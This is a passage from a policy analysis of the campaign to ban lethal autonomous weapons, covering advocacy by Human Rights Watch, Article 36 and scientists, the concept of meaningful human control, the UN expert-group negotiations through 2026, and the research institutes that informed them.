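The dates partly support both accounts. The memo came one month after Kellenberger's speech and five months before Article 36's announcement, so Human Rights Watch was considering the issue before it had a competitor. But it began work on its report only after the announcement, so Article 36 may have hurried it. Human Rights Watch's decision then brought in others, as Carpenter would expect. The wider claim that new campaigns start when old ones free up staff and money fits this case less well. Campaigns against nuclear weapons and against explosive weapons in towns were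 already running, and organisers complained that three campaigns at once left too little money for each.

### Letters, testimony and a film

In February 2013, Human Rights Watch wrote to ask for support from Russell, who had studied AI for decades and worked on verification for the nuclear test ban treaty. Russell was puzzled by the letter's talk of robots shooting children holding toy guns, and suggested starting with a professional code that would forbid computer scientists to design algorithms that can decide to kill people.

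Governments heard experts disagree at the first CCW meeting on autonomous weapons, in May 2014, where Sharkey debated Ronald Arkin, a roboticist at the Georgia Institute of Technology. Arkin argued that well-designed robots could behave more ethically than soldiers and so save civilians, and that a ban would be premature. But he supported a moratorium until governments had agreed on definitions and knew whether the humanitarian benefits were achievable.

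Russell addressed the CCW in 2015 and tried to settle three questions, including what "autonomy" meant and whether anyone could build the weapons. He compared autonomy to that of a chess program, whose author writes the rules for choosing moves but does not choose the moves. Human Rights Watch and a group of Nobel peace laureates had said that the weapons might be 20 to 30 years away, but Russell's colleagues in robotics said "18 months, tops", because all the components existed.

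Russell's last argument was that the weapons were against governments' own interests. A small armed quadcopter that needs no operator could be cheap enough to use by the million, which would make it a weapon of mass destruction that weaker states and armed groups could afford. President Nixon had renounced biological weapons in 1969 on similar grounds, after becoming convinced that they would reduce American security. But Russell found that the talk made him popular with the ambassadors of Cuba, Pakistan and Venezuela and unpopular with the Americans and the British.

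In July 2015 AI researchers published an open letter calling for a ban on offensive autonomous weapons beyond meaningful human control. The Future of Life Institute released it with some 1,500 signatures, according to Asaro's *Ban Killer Robots before They Become Weapons of Mass Destruction* in Scientific American. Russell later counted 4,667 AI researchers and nearly 27,000 others among the signatories. A second letter followed in 2017, after the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons had replaced its informal meetings with a Group of Governmental Experts. In it, the leaders of more than a hundred AI and robotics companies, including Elon Musk and DeepMind's Demis Hassabis, urged the UN to prevent an arms race in these weapons.

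Russell had meanwhile concluded that the public had the wrong idea of what autonomous weapons would look like. Russell and a film company made *Slaughterbots*, a short film funded by the Future of Life Institute. In it, an arms manufacturer presents a palm-sized drone that kills chosen individuals, and unknown attackers then use such drones against politicians and students. The film premiered at the CCW in November 2017 and soon had millions of views. The Russian ambassador asked angrily why delegates were discussing science fiction when such weapons were 25 or 30 years away.

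It is hard to find any effect of the letters or the film on governments' positions. *When stigmatization does not work* (Solovyeva and Hynek, 2023) lists the states that called for a ban on fully autonomous weapons and the year each first did so.

| Year | States calling for a ban for the first time |
|---|---|
| 2013 | 1 |
| 2014 | 4 |
| 2015 | 4 |
| 2016 | 10 |
| 2017 | 3 |
| 2018 | 5 |
| 2019 | 2 |

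The largest number of new supporters came in 2016, the year after the first letter. Nine of the ten were Latin American, and neighbouring governments following one another would explain that pattern better than a letter addressed to the whole world. The numbers were lower after the film, and the list contains none of the countries with the most advanced military robotics. China is listed separately because it supported a ban only on using the weapons, not on developing or producing them.

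Russell judged in 2022 that advocacy, public outreach and private talks among experts "have all yielded little progress so far". At one of the private talks, held in late 2019 at the Boston home of the physicist Max Tegmark, supporters and opponents of a ban considered a new idea. They discussed prohibiting only small anti-personnel weapons by setting a minimum weight and explosive payload, modelled on an 1868 declaration against exploding projectiles under 400 grams. Such a ban would rule out swarms of cheap weapons but let the major powers keep their autonomous tanks and submarines. Russell thought this better than nothing but feared that it would concede the principle that machines may decide whom to kill.

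### Researchers as employees

AI researchers could also refuse to do the work. Belfield (2020), in *Activism by the AI Community*, reviewed their activism from 2013 to 2019 and attributed its successes to two kinds of power. As an epistemic community, they had access to decision-makers and had spoken up early on a new and uncertain question. As employees, they had skills that companies could not easily replace.

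The second kind of power produced quicker results. In April 2018 about 50 researchers announced a boycott of KAIST, a South Korean university, because they believed one of its centres was developing autonomous weapons with the arms company Hanwha Systems. KAIST soon said it would not work on them. That month about 3,000 Google employees signed a letter against Project Maven, a contract with the US Defense Department. In June Google said it would not renew the contract and published AI principles. Belfield describes the employees as a third party whose consent the government and the company's managers had not realised they needed.

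Belfield doubted that this would last. Universities were training many more AI specialists, which would weaken each one's bargaining position unless demand grew as fast. Newcomers who had not spent years at the same small conferences might not share the older researchers' views. The terms of the debate would also become more settled, so advice would have less influence on them than it had early on.

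In February 2025 Google reversed one of the main gains by removing the commitment not to build weapons from its 2018 principles. Researchers had won a policy that managers could withdraw, so its removal does not show that the researchers had stopped caring. Google-owned DeepMind had signed a separate pledge in 2018 not to take part in or support the development of lethal autonomous weapons. By 2022 Russell was trying a different kind of institution, asking the professional societies for engineers and computer scientists to take their own positions.

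### Whether landmines were the right model

In 2020, Belfield thought the campaign's prospects looked similar to those of the landmine and cluster munitions campaigns at the same stage. Two political scientists in Germany, one of them a member of ICRAC, were soon less hopeful. They compared the campaign with the earlier ones against anti-personnel landmines and blinding lasers, and argued that it had copied a method that depended on features autonomous weapons lack.

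Campaigners against landmines had statistics from field hospitals and photographs of people who had lost limbs. Opponents of blinding lasers had few victims to point to, because they wanted a ban before armies adopted the weapon, but anyone can imagine going blind. The Red Cross held four expert meetings on the technical, medical, psychological and legal questions between 1989 and 1991, and the United States went from opposing a ban to supporting a narrow one. Both campaigns could also appeal to established law, which prohibited weapons that caused unnecessary suffering, as lasers did, or that struck soldiers and civilians indiscriminately, as mines did.

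Autonomy causes no characteristic injury. Engineers can add it to almost any weapon, to different degrees, and an observer may be unable to tell an autonomous drone from a remotely piloted one. This makes it hard to define which weapons a ban would cover. The legal argument was also weaker. Even opponents of autonomous weapons accepted that armed forces could use some of them lawfully, and the claim that machines cannot distinguish civilians from fighters might become false as the technology improved.

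The two political scientists therefore recommended three changes. The campaign should rest its case on human dignity, since letting a machine decide to kill would be wrong however accurate it became. It should ask for a positive duty to keep weapons under human control, which would not require a list of prohibited machines. And it should stay in the CCW but challenge its practice of deciding by consensus, which they regarded as a tradition rather than a strict requirement of the convention.

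They advised against leaving the CCW because the landmine campaign had left it under better conditions. Canada had led the landmine talks outside the CCW, which allowed decisions by a two-thirds majority and produced a treaty in 14 months. In 2020, only 30 states supported a ban on autonomous weapons, and no influential government had offered to lead separate talks.

The campaign's leading members sought a ban partly because they had spent two decades learning how to ban weapons on humanitarian grounds and already knew and trusted one another. "We don't do arms control," the campaign's coordinator told Eilstrup-Sangiovanni and Breen. "What we do is humanitarian disarmament." The laser ban also showed that governments could prohibit a weapon before it was in general use, and delegates at the 2014 meeting cited it repeatedly. *Making the Case* (2016), by Human Rights Watch and Harvard, restated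 the argument and still called for a pre-emptive ban. A simple prohibition may also last longer than a complicated one. Russell credits the success of the bans on chemical and biological weapons partly to their moral simplicity.

Russell agreed with the two political scientists that the emphasis on accidental targeting had been a mistake, but did not think an appeal to dignity should replace it. Russell argued that governments that distrust one another's morals will not give up a weapon for moral reasons alone. The disagreement is partly about whom to persuade. An appeal to dignity may win over the public and governments without such weapons, but governments building them may respond only to arguments about their own security.

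The campaign changed its policy, and some of the changes came before the advice. Heyns had raised the issue of the value of life in 2013. In a 2018 report with Harvard, Human Rights Watch appealed to dignity and the public conscience, and described a requirement for meaningful human control as equivalent to a ban. A year later, the campaign included a positive duty of human control in its proposed treaty elements. It also began to say "autonomous" weapons instead of "fully autonomous" weapons, which made its definition fit real systems better.

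The advice on which forum to use had less effect. Treaty supporters did not get majority voting in the CCW and opened their second track at the General Assembly instead. The warning against leaving the CCW too early looks sounder, since they also stayed in the GGE, where support for negotiations kept growing.

### What joining a campaign did to the scientists

A 2020 study of ICRAC by two scholars, one of whom had written for its website, found that the scientists persuaded diplomats to address their concerns, and that working with diplomats also changed the scientists. ICRAC went from a loose scholarly collective interested in the process of inquiry to a more conventional civil society organisation, a change the study calls "gentrification".

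The change in ICRAC's demands seems to fit this explanation. Sharkey first asked for a code of conduct, but ICRAC later joined a coalition that wanted a ban. Eilstrup-Sangiovanni and Breen argue that regulation would have relied on what ICRAC's members knew about programming and degrees of autonomy, while a ban relied on the skills of Human Rights Watch. But ICRAC's *Scientists' Call to Ban Autonomous Lethal Robots* apparently dates from September 2012, two months before *Losing Humanity*. If that date is right, the scientists had moved towards a ban before the coalition existed, so diplomacy cannot be the whole explanation.

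The best defence of ICRAC's alliance with professional campaigners is that it worked. In three years as an independent group of academics, ICRAC had not got the issue onto any government's agenda at the UN. Within a year and a half of the alliance, Sharkey and Asaro were both speaking to the CCW as invited experts. ICRAC also kept its scholarly identity. In its statement to the General Assembly's consultations, Asaro introduced it both as a group of academics and researchers from fields including computer science, law and philosophy, and as a co-founder of the campaign (ICRAC, 2025). A delegate who opposes a treaty can cite ICRAC's role in the campaign as a reason to discount its academic standing.

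### The cost of the killer robot

The campaign's coordinator credited Jody Williams, who had led the campaign against landmines, with its name. The phrase "killer robots" was older. *Newsweek* had used it in a headline in 1984, and Sparrow as the title of a 2007 article. It attracted journalists, who illustrated their reports with pictures from *The Terminator*.

Solovyeva and Hynek believe this alarm did harm. They argue that stigmatising a weapon works when people know exactly what it is, and that the campaign attracted so many supporters that it lost control of its message. Amnesty International's definition required a human target, but Human Rights Watch's did not. PAX, a Dutch peace organisation, said killer robots did not yet exist, while another group said they were already here. Some supporters wanted to ban weapons that use AI, and others pointed out that an autonomous weapon need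 not use it. Supporters then linked the weapons to general fears of AI, to weapons of mass destruction and to science fiction, which made the danger more vivid but made it harder to tell which weapons the campaign meant.

Opponents used the confusion. Russia told the GGE in 2017 that the main problem was the lack of working samples, and China said in 2018 that the weapons still had no agreed definition. In 2020 Christopher Ford, a senior US official, mocked the campaign's imagery of "Skynet", the computer network in the *Terminator* films, and asked who would not oppose such killer robots. Solovyeva and Hynek suggest a more expert debate that aims for a minimum everyone can accept.

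They concede that campaigners tried to correct the Terminator image. Sharkey said in 2013 that the weapons were not self-willed Terminators, and Russell asked journalists to stop using the image. Russell reports that stills from *Slaughterbots* gradually began to replace it. But the Russian ambassador dismissed *Slaughterbots* as science fiction too, although its drones were small, mindless and built from familiar parts. The United States argued that autonomy could make attacks more accurate and protect civilians, an objection that does not depend on how campaigners depict the weapons. Better pictures would have removed an easy reply, but they would probably not have changed either government's position.

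Whether or not the imagery alienated the major powers, it has another drawback. Bode and Huelss argue that treating autonomous weapons as a future problem draws attention away from automated features that armed forces already use, and from how these features are affecting security policy.

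## Offering a concept governments can adopt: meaningful human control

Article 36, the British group that was first to call for a ban, also supplied the phrase "meaningful human control". In March 2013 a British defence minister told Parliament that the operation of weapons would always be under human control. The next month, Article 36 replied in a paper on British policy that the promise meant little until the government explained what counted as control. The group asked the government to commit to meaningful human control over every individual attack.

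The argument, which Article 36 later set out more formally, starts from two cases that hardly anyone would accept: a machine that uses force with no human control at all, and a person who presses "fire" whenever a computer prompts them to, without knowing what the weapon is about to hit. Someone who rejects both has already agreed that human control must meet some minimum standard, and governments can then negotiate what that standard is. The group acknowledged that other adjectives might work as well as "meaningful" and said it wanted the phrase to start a discussion.

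In November 2013 the group sent CCW delegates a memorandum with a first answer. According to the memorandum, the people who plan and launch an attack need enough information about the target, its surroundings and the weapon's likely effects. One of them has to take a positive step to start the attack, and they must all be accountable for the result.

Diplomats took up the phrase within months. At the first CCW meeting on the subject, in May 2014, some delegations thought the notion might help them deal with autonomy, and others wanted to study it further. Shared wording is better evidence of influence in 2014 than in 2024 because the phrase was then new and had a known source. It shows that Article 36 changed the diplomats' vocabulary, but not that any government changed its policy. Article 36 also had help from the rest of the campaign. It was still a member in 2022, when it was part of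 the campaign's delegation to the GGE (United Nations, 2022).

### What the phrase asks of a weapon

Two American defence analysts, Horowitz and Scharre (2015), began *Meaningful Human Control in Weapon Systems* with the way soldiers use ordinary weapons. Gunners fire shells at places they cannot see, and some missiles home in on a target after launch. A standard that condemned all this would reach far beyond autonomous weapons, so Horowitz and Scharre took existing practice as their starting point. They proposed three elements:

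- operators make informed, conscious decisions about using the weapon
- they know enough about the target, the weapon and the circumstances to judge whether the attack is lawful
- design, testing and training are good enough for them to control the weapon effectively

Roff and Moyes (2016) asked for more in *Meaningful Human Control, Artificial Intelligence and Autonomous Weapons*: predictable, reliable and transparent technology, accurate information for the user, and accountability afterwards. They also wanted a person to be able to judge and act in time, including by intervening once the weapon is operating. Horowitz and Scharre had not made this last requirement a separate element, and delegations were still arguing about it in September 2026.

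Governments gradually turned these ideas into practical limits. In 2023, the UN's Group of Governmental Experts (GGE) on lethal autonomous weapons systems concluded that states should limit the types of targets and the duration and scope of operations, according to Digital Watch's *GGE on lethal autonomous weapons systems adopts 2023 report*. The group's *Rolling text* (18 December 2025) keeps the limits on target types, duration and area, and adds one on the number of engagements. It also requires that someone be able to deactivate the weapon in time, or that the weapon be able to destroy or disable itself. Under the text, the weapon must not significantly change the parameters of its mission without human intervention.

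Two hypothetical weapons show what such limits achieve. Both use recognition software that mistakes one civilian object in a hundred for a target. The first is a gun that guards an air base against rockets, and the second is a drone that searches the countryside for armoured vehicles. All the figures are illustrative.

| | Gun at the base | Searching drone |
|---|---|---|
| Targets | Fast objects heading for the base | Armoured vehicles |
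| Area | 12 square kilometres | 400 square kilometres |
| Time in automatic mode | 10 minutes | 6 hours |
| What the operator knows | The current radar picture | What reconnaissance showed before launch |
| Ability to intervene | The crew can switch it off, but has seconds to judge each target | Depends on a radio link |
| Civilian objects it examines | 1 | 200 |
| Chance of at least one wrongful attack | 1% | 87% |

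The last figure is 1 − 0.99²⁰⁰, which assumes that the errors are independent. If the commander confines the drone to 20 square kilometres for half an hour, it covers a twentieth of the area for a twelfth of the time. If traffic is evenly spread, the drone will then meet fewer than one civilian vehicle on average, and the risk falls below 1% with the same software. The commander can also check such a small area shortly before launch to see whether a bus route runs through it. Limiting the drone to one engagement would prevent a second mistake, though not the first.

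For limits on target type, the Red Cross distinguishes objects that are military by nature, such as tanks and warships, from objects that are military only because of how someone is using them. ICRC's *Working paper submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) gives the example of a civilian bus that carries soldiers for a while and then returns to carrying passengers. A drone launched while the soldiers were aboard might strike after they had left. A tank does not become a civilian object in the same way, so limiting a drone to tanks reduces this risk.

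The six-hour search also makes it unclear what counts as an individual attack. The operator approves the mission once, but the drone may strike five vehicles in five villages, and the law requires a judgement about civilian harm for each attack. If an army could call the whole mission one attack, one judgement would cover all five strikes. Article 36 asked for control over individual attacks partly to prevent this.

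### Standards that air defence had already lowered

The gun does well in this comparison, and governments are especially keen to keep weapons like it, but its crew may have less control than the table suggests. In *Prospects for the Global Governance of Autonomous Weapons*, Bode, Huelss and colleagues (2023) draw on detailed studies of air defence systems, in which the operator often chooses from targets the system proposes or has a short time to veto an attack. They take three conditions for meaningful control from research on human operators: the operator must understand how the system reaches its decisions, understand the situation, and be able to question the system's recommendations. They conclude that operators of air defence systems do not meet these conditions. Automation has reduced the number of tasks these operators perform but made the remaining ones more complicated.

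Bode and colleagues argue that armed forces lowered their governments' standards by repeatedly designing, buying and using such systems until a reduced human role seemed appropriate. No government announced the change. Their argument is a serious problem for Horowitz and Scharre's starting point. If existing practice sets the standard and already gives operators too little control, a new weapon can meet the standard and still be poorly controlled.

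A dispute in September 2026 shows how this can affect negotiations. One proposal would have required people to remain able to act on their judgement throughout a weapon's operation. Singapore objected that this was impossible in air defence, where threats arrive within seconds, too fast for a person to intervene meaningfully. The objection is technically sound, but the same time limit does not apply to a drone that searches for vehicles for six hours, and a rule could treat the two differently.

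### Governments that accepted, altered or refused the phrase

The American formula, "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", which the Pentagon adopted in November 2012, is older than Article 36's phrase, so it is a rival to meaningful human control and not a diluted version of it. A commander can complete the judgment before launch by deciding that an attack is lawful and necessary, while "control" suggests that this decision continues to govern what the weapon does. "Appropriate" also allows the human role to shrink when a machine performs better. The United States told the GGE in 2018 that less human involvement might be more appropriate in some defensive systems, because the machine can hit incoming projectiles faster and more accurately than a gunner.

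China accepted the phrase "meaningful human control" but proposed a very narrow ban. Its 2022 working paper would prohibit only "unacceptable" weapons, which, as the Lieber Institute explains, must meet all five criteria: they are lethal, operate with no possibility of human intervention, cannot be terminated, have indiscriminate effects, and evolve in ways that nobody controls. A weapon that can be switched off would therefore escape the ban, however badly it distinguishes soldiers from civilians. The law of armed conflict already prohibits weapons that are indiscriminate by nature, so China's ban would probably cover almost nothing that is now lawful. China was still using these criteria in 2025. For weapons outside the ban, it asks only for "appropriate" human involvement.

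Governments understood human control differently. One study examined what 34 participants, including governments and civil society organisations, said and wrote in the GGE between 2017 and 2022. Its author, who attended some of the meetings, sorted the statements into five accounts of what human control is for.

| Who gave this account | What human control meant |
|---|---|
| Stop Killer Robots, the Non-Aligned Movement and a group of ten mostly Latin American states | A moral duty, because a machine that decides to kill violates human dignity |
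| Austria, Brazil, Chile, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand | People, not machines, must make the decisions in war |
| France, Germany, the Netherlands, Switzerland and, to some extent, China | A way to make sure that attacks comply with the law |
| Australia, Canada, Japan, South Korea, the United Kingdom, the United States | A technical problem that better systems and teamwork between people and machines can solve |
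| India, Israel, Russia | Something people always have, so no new rule is necessary |

The last two groups avoided Article 36's phrase and spoke of "supervision", "involvement" or "judgement". Most of the other delegations gradually dropped "meaningful" too, because it was so hard to agree on what it meant. The International Committee of the Red Cross kept the word, and its November statement, *Autonomous weapons* (2026), still urged states to preserve meaningful human control.

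The study warned that such a vague concept can legitimise the weapons it was meant to limit. Once everyone agrees that weapons must stay under human control, a government benefits from showing that its own weapons meet that standard. If nobody has defined the standard, the government can choose a definition that its weapons meet. Israel argued in 2018 that people will always be the ones who use weapons, including autonomous ones. On that view, every weapon is under human control by definition, so the concept cannot exclude any weapon.

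This danger is real, but the study analyses arguments and does not trace a decision to build or buy a weapon. The decline in control that Bode and colleagues describe began long before 2013, so the phrase cannot have started it. But the phrase could make the decline easier to defend, since a ministry can now call it human control when a crew has a few seconds to veto an attack.

### From "human judgement and control" to "control and human judgment"

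The chair used a longer phrase in the GGE's rolling text, "context-appropriate human judgement and control". It looks like a compromise that takes "appropriate" and "judgement" from the American formula and "control" from Article 36's. "Context-appropriate" means that how much control is needed depends on the situation, so a gun at a base and a drone over a town would need different measures. Delegations disagreed about the phrase enough that the chair wrote a background paper on it, which Reaching Critical Will lists among the documents for 2025.

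The wording was once much stronger. Digital Watch reports that a version from November 2024 prohibited the use of autonomous weapons that operate without context-appropriate human control and judgement. By December 2025, the text no longer included this prohibition. It stated that human judgement and control "is needed" for compliance with international law, and that states "should" ensure it through the measures listed.

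*CCW Report, Vol. 14, No. 1* (Acheson, 2026) reported that the chair also moved the phrase from the text's section on existing law to the section on rules specific to autonomous weapons. This addressed the objection that existing law does not mention human control. It also suited supporters of a treaty because it presented human control as something a new instrument would add. Some observers at the chair's consultation still wanted a clear statement that people must always keep judgement and control over a weapon's critical functions.

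In March 2026 the United States rejected the term "human control" and proposed "good faith human judgement and care" instead, according to Varella (2026), in *CCW Report, Vol. 14, No. 2*. "Good faith" concerns the commander's state of mind, so an honest commander who badly misunderstood a weapon might meet the standard. Many delegations found the proposal too weak. Pakistan argued that delegations should ask whether a safeguard could meet present-day challenges rather than whether its wording already appeared in the law.

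At the final session the chair proposed putting "control" first, so that the phrase would read "control and human judgment". "Human" had applied to both nouns, but in the new order it clearly applies only to judgment. The United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026), an automatic transcript, records that Israel supported the change because the old order could suggest continuous human control over the weapon while it operates. Israel listed other stages at which people exercise judgment, including system design, mission planning and activation. The United Kingdom added that human mechanisms are only one kind of control that may be necessary.

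Portugal insisted that control must be inherently human. Canada, Greece and Panama preferred the original wording but would accept the new one, Greece because the rest of the paragraph made clear that humans exercise the control. The Red Cross also accepted the new structure. It said that existing law requires people to control a weapon's effects in the circumstances of each attack, but not necessarily to control the weapon directly. This is a more modest demand than Roff and Moyes had made, and it fits missiles and shells as well as autonomous weapons.

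Delegations fought just as hard over the measures listed under the phrase. The Red Cross called them a minimum that states must not treat as optional, and pointed out that they set no maximum area or time. Bangladesh complained that expressions such as "can limit" and "inter alia" risked turning safeguards into options. Canada replied that the measures depended on context and were neither existing nor cumulative obligations. By then the draft had lost both the limit on the number of engagements and the restriction to military objectives. The Red Cross wanted the second restriction back in a narrower form, covering only objectives that are military by nature.

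Another United Nations transcript shows that, with a day and a half left, the chair sent the paragraphs on the human role to an informal evening meeting because delegations regarded them as a package. Much of the late bargaining is therefore missing from the public record. *US and Russia Led Efforts to Drop 'Human Review Safeguards'* (Yu, 2026) relays a *Washington Post* account, based partly on anonymous sources, that American and Russian diplomats used the last 15 hours to secure the removal of requirements that the weapons operate predictably and reliably and that a person review targets. The predictability requirement had already been removed once, by January, before returning in the July draft.

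The adopted report still requires control and human judgement and lists measures for exercising them. But before adoption, Türkiye stated for the record that these words set no standard beyond existing law and do not require constant direct human control at every phase of a weapon's use. A week later Russia, which says human control is important for legal compliance, told delegates that states should decide its forms and methods for themselves. Its statement is in the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*, a transcript of the preparatory meeting.

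### Whether vagueness helped or did harm

Vagueness only partly helped the phrase "meaningful human control" to spread. Austria and China could both use it because it committed neither to the other's policy, but its vagueness did not persuade the United States, Israel or Russia. Israel objected that the phrase might require continuous control. Vagueness also slowed the talks. *International Regulation of Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (Liu and Harjani, 2026) identifies the ambiguity of judgement and control, which existing law does not define, as the major point of contention over the human role. Panama, however, told the GGE that human control was neither new nor vague after more than ten years of discussion.

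The second half fits the drafts less well. If vagueness had been the main weakness, the text should have improved as governments replaced the phrase with details. It did for a while, from the limits agreed in 2023 to the longer list of December 2025. But several of the provisions removed in 2026 were among the most specific, such as the limit on engagements and the human review of targets. They were easy to understand, and under the consensus rule a few determined delegations could get them removed. The general requirement survived because Türkiye and Russia could accept it while denying that it created new obligations.

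A more exact phrase would probably not have produced a stronger text in the GGE. If Article 36 had asked in 2013 for a person to approve every target, its proposal would have ruled out the automatic mode of the Phalanx, giving governments that own such guns an immediate reason to refuse. The phrase's vagueness did more harm by making it hard to hold governments to what they had accepted. When a state declares that its weapons are under human control, nobody can show that it is wrong without a limit on area, time or targets to check the weapons against.

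## Producing research that opposing governments will use

To agree on limits on area, time or targets, negotiators need to know what existing weapons do and how armed forces use them. Campaigners can tell them, but a delegation that opposes a treaty has reason to distrust campaigners. Several research institutes have tried to supply the same knowledge without campaigning, so that governments on both sides would read it. They publish primers and background papers before sessions, hold events alongside the meetings, talk privately with officials, and run exercises in which experts make decisions about an imaginary attack.

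### SIPRI's survey of existing weapons

When governments set up the GGE in December 2016, they did not agree on what autonomy was or whether any autonomous weapons existed. That month SIPRI published a primer, *Mapping the Development of Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2016), which noted that several governments had asked for more conceptual and technical groundwork. SIPRI published the full survey in November 2017, the month the GGE first met.

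For their survey *Mapping the Development of Autonomy in Weapon Systems*, Boulanin and Verbruggen (2017) spent a year collecting information on military systems from twelve major arms-producing countries. Their sources ranged from industry guides and interviews to YouTube videos. They looked for three independent sources on each system and colour-coded the information by reliability. By April 2017 they had recorded 381 systems with at least one autonomous function, 175 of them armed.

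In most cases the function was steering or navigation, which worries few people. But 154 systems could do at least part of the work of finding and attacking a target. Of these, 49 could attack without an operator's direct involvement, and 50 left the decision to attack to the operator. For another 31, public sources did not show which was the case. The remaining 24 were surveillance systems, nearly all unarmed, that passed information about targets to others.

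Most of the 49 systems protected ships, bases or vehicles against incoming projectiles while a person supervised. The only offensive type was the loitering weapon, which circles over an area until it finds a target. People decided in advance where it would fly, for how long, and what kinds of target it could attack.

Boulanin and Verbruggen also explained how crude the recognition software was. It compared sensor data with stored signatures, such as a tank's shape and height or a submarine's sound. Robotic sentry guns could detect a person but not tell a soldier from a civilian. One South Korean model, since retired, could recognise raised arms as surrender. False detections increased in bad weather or against a cluttered background. Machine learning could improve recognition, but in 2017 its use in weapons was still experimental because nobody could reliably predict what a trained system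 would do with unfamiliar data.

Both sides could use these findings. A campaigner could point to 49 systems that already attacked without an operator's direct involvement, and Stop Killer Robots' *Mapping the Development of Autonomy in Weapons Systems* lists the survey among the campaign's resources. An opponent of new rules could point out that most of the 49 were defensive and supervised. Delegates could also cite the survey in response to Russia's complaint to the GGE that year about the lack of working samples. That would not refute Russia, however, because a government that reserves the word "autonomous" for machines with no human oversight can say that none of the 49 qualifies.

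Boulanin and Verbruggen advised the GGE to discuss autonomy in particular functions, such as selecting a target, instead of arguing about which weapons were autonomous as a whole. They credited this approach partly to UNIDIR, the UN's disarmament research institute, citing its 2014 paper and a statement its chief of operations made to CCW delegates in 2016. This influence is well documented, but it is influence on another research institute rather than on a government.

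### Papers that follow the negotiators' agenda

UNIDIR produced 15 in-depth studies of the subject between 2013 and 2021. Few delegates would have had time to read them all. *UNIDIR on Lethal Autonomous Weapons* (Spazian, Holland Michel and Anand, 2021) therefore grouped the studies' findings under the GGE's topics, including definitions, the human element, responsibility and legal reviews. Each section summarised what delegations had said about a topic, then listed UNIDIR's findings.

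The timing, like the format, seems to have been deliberate. The paper cites informal consultations that ended in early July 2021, and UNIDIR (2021) included it in a publication list dated 28 July. The next GGE session opened on 3 August, according to Reaching Critical Will's *2021 CCW Group of Governmental Experts on lethal autonomous weapon systems* (2021).

The section on responsibility illustrates the tone. It may be impossible to hold a commander responsible for a technical failure nobody could have anticipated. Yet everyone knows that all autonomous systems sometimes fail, so perhaps the commander should have anticipated some harm, even without knowing when or how. Spazian and colleagues called this a paradox and a possible challenge to accountability, and left governments to decide how the law should address it.

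In March 2017 the German foreign office began funding the International Panel on the Regulation of Autonomous Weapons (iPRAW), which the German Institute for International and Security Affairs (SWP) organised with the Applied Physics Laboratory at Johns Hopkins University. Members came from several countries and from engineering, law, ethics, political science and military analysis. The panel was to meet seven times in Berlin over two years, for two and a half days each time. Members could use what they heard but could not reveal who had said it. They tried to reach a consensus before publishing.

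iPRAW's *Focus on Computational Methods in the Context of LAWS* (2017) was ready for the first GGE session. In it the panel recommended saying "computational methods" instead of "AI", which can suggest that a machine has intentions. It also warned that errors accumulate when software handles one step of an attack after another. With illustrative figures, if each of five steps works 95% of the time and the errors are independent, all five will work only 77% of the time. The panel's concern was greater than this, because an early mistake can also cause later ones. It pointed out a dilemma about predictability as well. Commanders need a weapon to behave predictably, but an enemy who can predict its behaviour can deceive it.

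The panel came closer than SIPRI to proposing rules. It wrote that a regulation should require commanders to think ahead about what they are committing a weapon to do, to set limits on the mission and to oversee it. But it referred throughout to a "potential regulation", so a government could accept its advice on what a rule should contain without accepting that there should be one.

In April 2018, the panel presented its third report at an event in the building where the GGE was meeting (Digital Watch, *The human role in LAWS*, 2018). The panel had intended to finish that year but continued. iPRAW's *Building Blocks for a Regulation of LAWS and Human Control* (2021) set out the problems a regulation should address and the elements it could include, with the human role at its centre.

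### Twenty-five decisions about an attack

A delegate can read a paper and still say only what their government's instructions allow. In a tabletop exercise, participants have to decide a specific case, which their government's general position may not settle. UNIDIR ran an exercise on armed drones in November 2018, in which diplomats and military advisers represented fictitious states. Herby (2018) reported in *Tabletop Exercise on Armed UAVs* that participants attached different meanings to the use of drones at different points in the exercise, which could be dangerous in a real crisis.

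UNIDIR then ran a much larger series of exercises on autonomous weapons. At the time, the GGE had a mandate to produce consensus recommendations by the end of 2021, but its members had not agreed on what people must do when such a weapon attacks. Between September 2020 and June 2021, 198 experts from 75 countries took part in six regional exercises. Governments nominated some of the experts, and UNIDIR invited the others as independent experts. The published list includes only 71 of the countries, among them the United States, Russia, India and Ukraine, but not China or Israel.

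Persi Paoli, Spazian and Anand (2021), in *Table-Top Exercises on the Human Element and Autonomous Weapons Systems*, describe how the exercises worked. After a trial run, the organisers left out the planning of an attack and concentrated on carrying it out, so that participants would have more time for each decision. They divided this phase into five steps:

- find the target
- fix and track it, which includes confirming its identity and watching its surroundings
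- target, meaning the last checks on risk, orders and the law
- engage, by releasing the weapon or calling off the attack
- assess the result and decide whether to attack again

For each step, participants chose one of four levels of human control. An operator could do the task directly. The machine could do it, with a person required to approve specific actions ("human in the loop"). The machine could act by itself while a person supervised and could intervene ("on the loop"), or it could act without supervision ("off the loop").

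Each participant chose a level for every step, first without a scenario and then for each of four scenarios, making 25 decisions in all. Every scenario was set on land during a war between two states. The scenarios differed in whether the target was fixed or mobile, whether there were people in it, whether its location was known, and how much the attack endangered civilians and their buildings. Technical experts judged what the technology could do, military experts what would give an advantage, and legal experts what would be lawful. The participants then discussed which features of each scenario had affected their choices.

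| Step | What participants tended to choose |
|---|---|
| Find, fix and track | The most autonomy. Technical and military experts leaned towards supervision or none, while lawyers wanted human approval where civilians were at greater risk |
| Target | More human control where civilians were at greater risk. Lawyers leaned towards direct control, and the others would also consider human approval |
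| Engage | The strictest control in most scenarios, but an almost even split across all four levels when the target's location was known and the risk to civilians was low or absent |
| Assess | The widest spread, with military experts the most willing to leave the task to the machine |

Participants did not reach a consensus, and few chose either extreme across the steps. No scenario led them to permit or forbid every degree of autonomy throughout. A participant's answer for one step also depended on the answers for the others, since a machine that has found its target without help may need a more careful check before it fires. A treaty rule about the moment of firing might therefore be too strict for one weapon and too lax for another.

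Persi Paoli and colleagues nevertheless concluded firmly that systems that perform all five steps without any human control or supervision are "not technically feasible, militarily desirable or legally permissible". They based this on the discussions, since they had designed the scoring to provoke debate and not to produce statistics. That summer, Spazian and colleagues, who included two of the same authors, repeated the conclusion but added "in all likelihood". The hedge was sensible, because the exercises assumed that technology would improve only gradually over the next five to ten years. The judgement about feasibility was therefore always likely to become outdated sooner than the legal one.

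The conclusion is also narrower than it may seem. The exercises excluded software that helps commanders plan attacks, and people were assumed to have made the earlier decisions before each scenario began. Governments could accept that a person should have a role in at least one step of using any weapon and still disagree about almost every weapon they were likely to buy.

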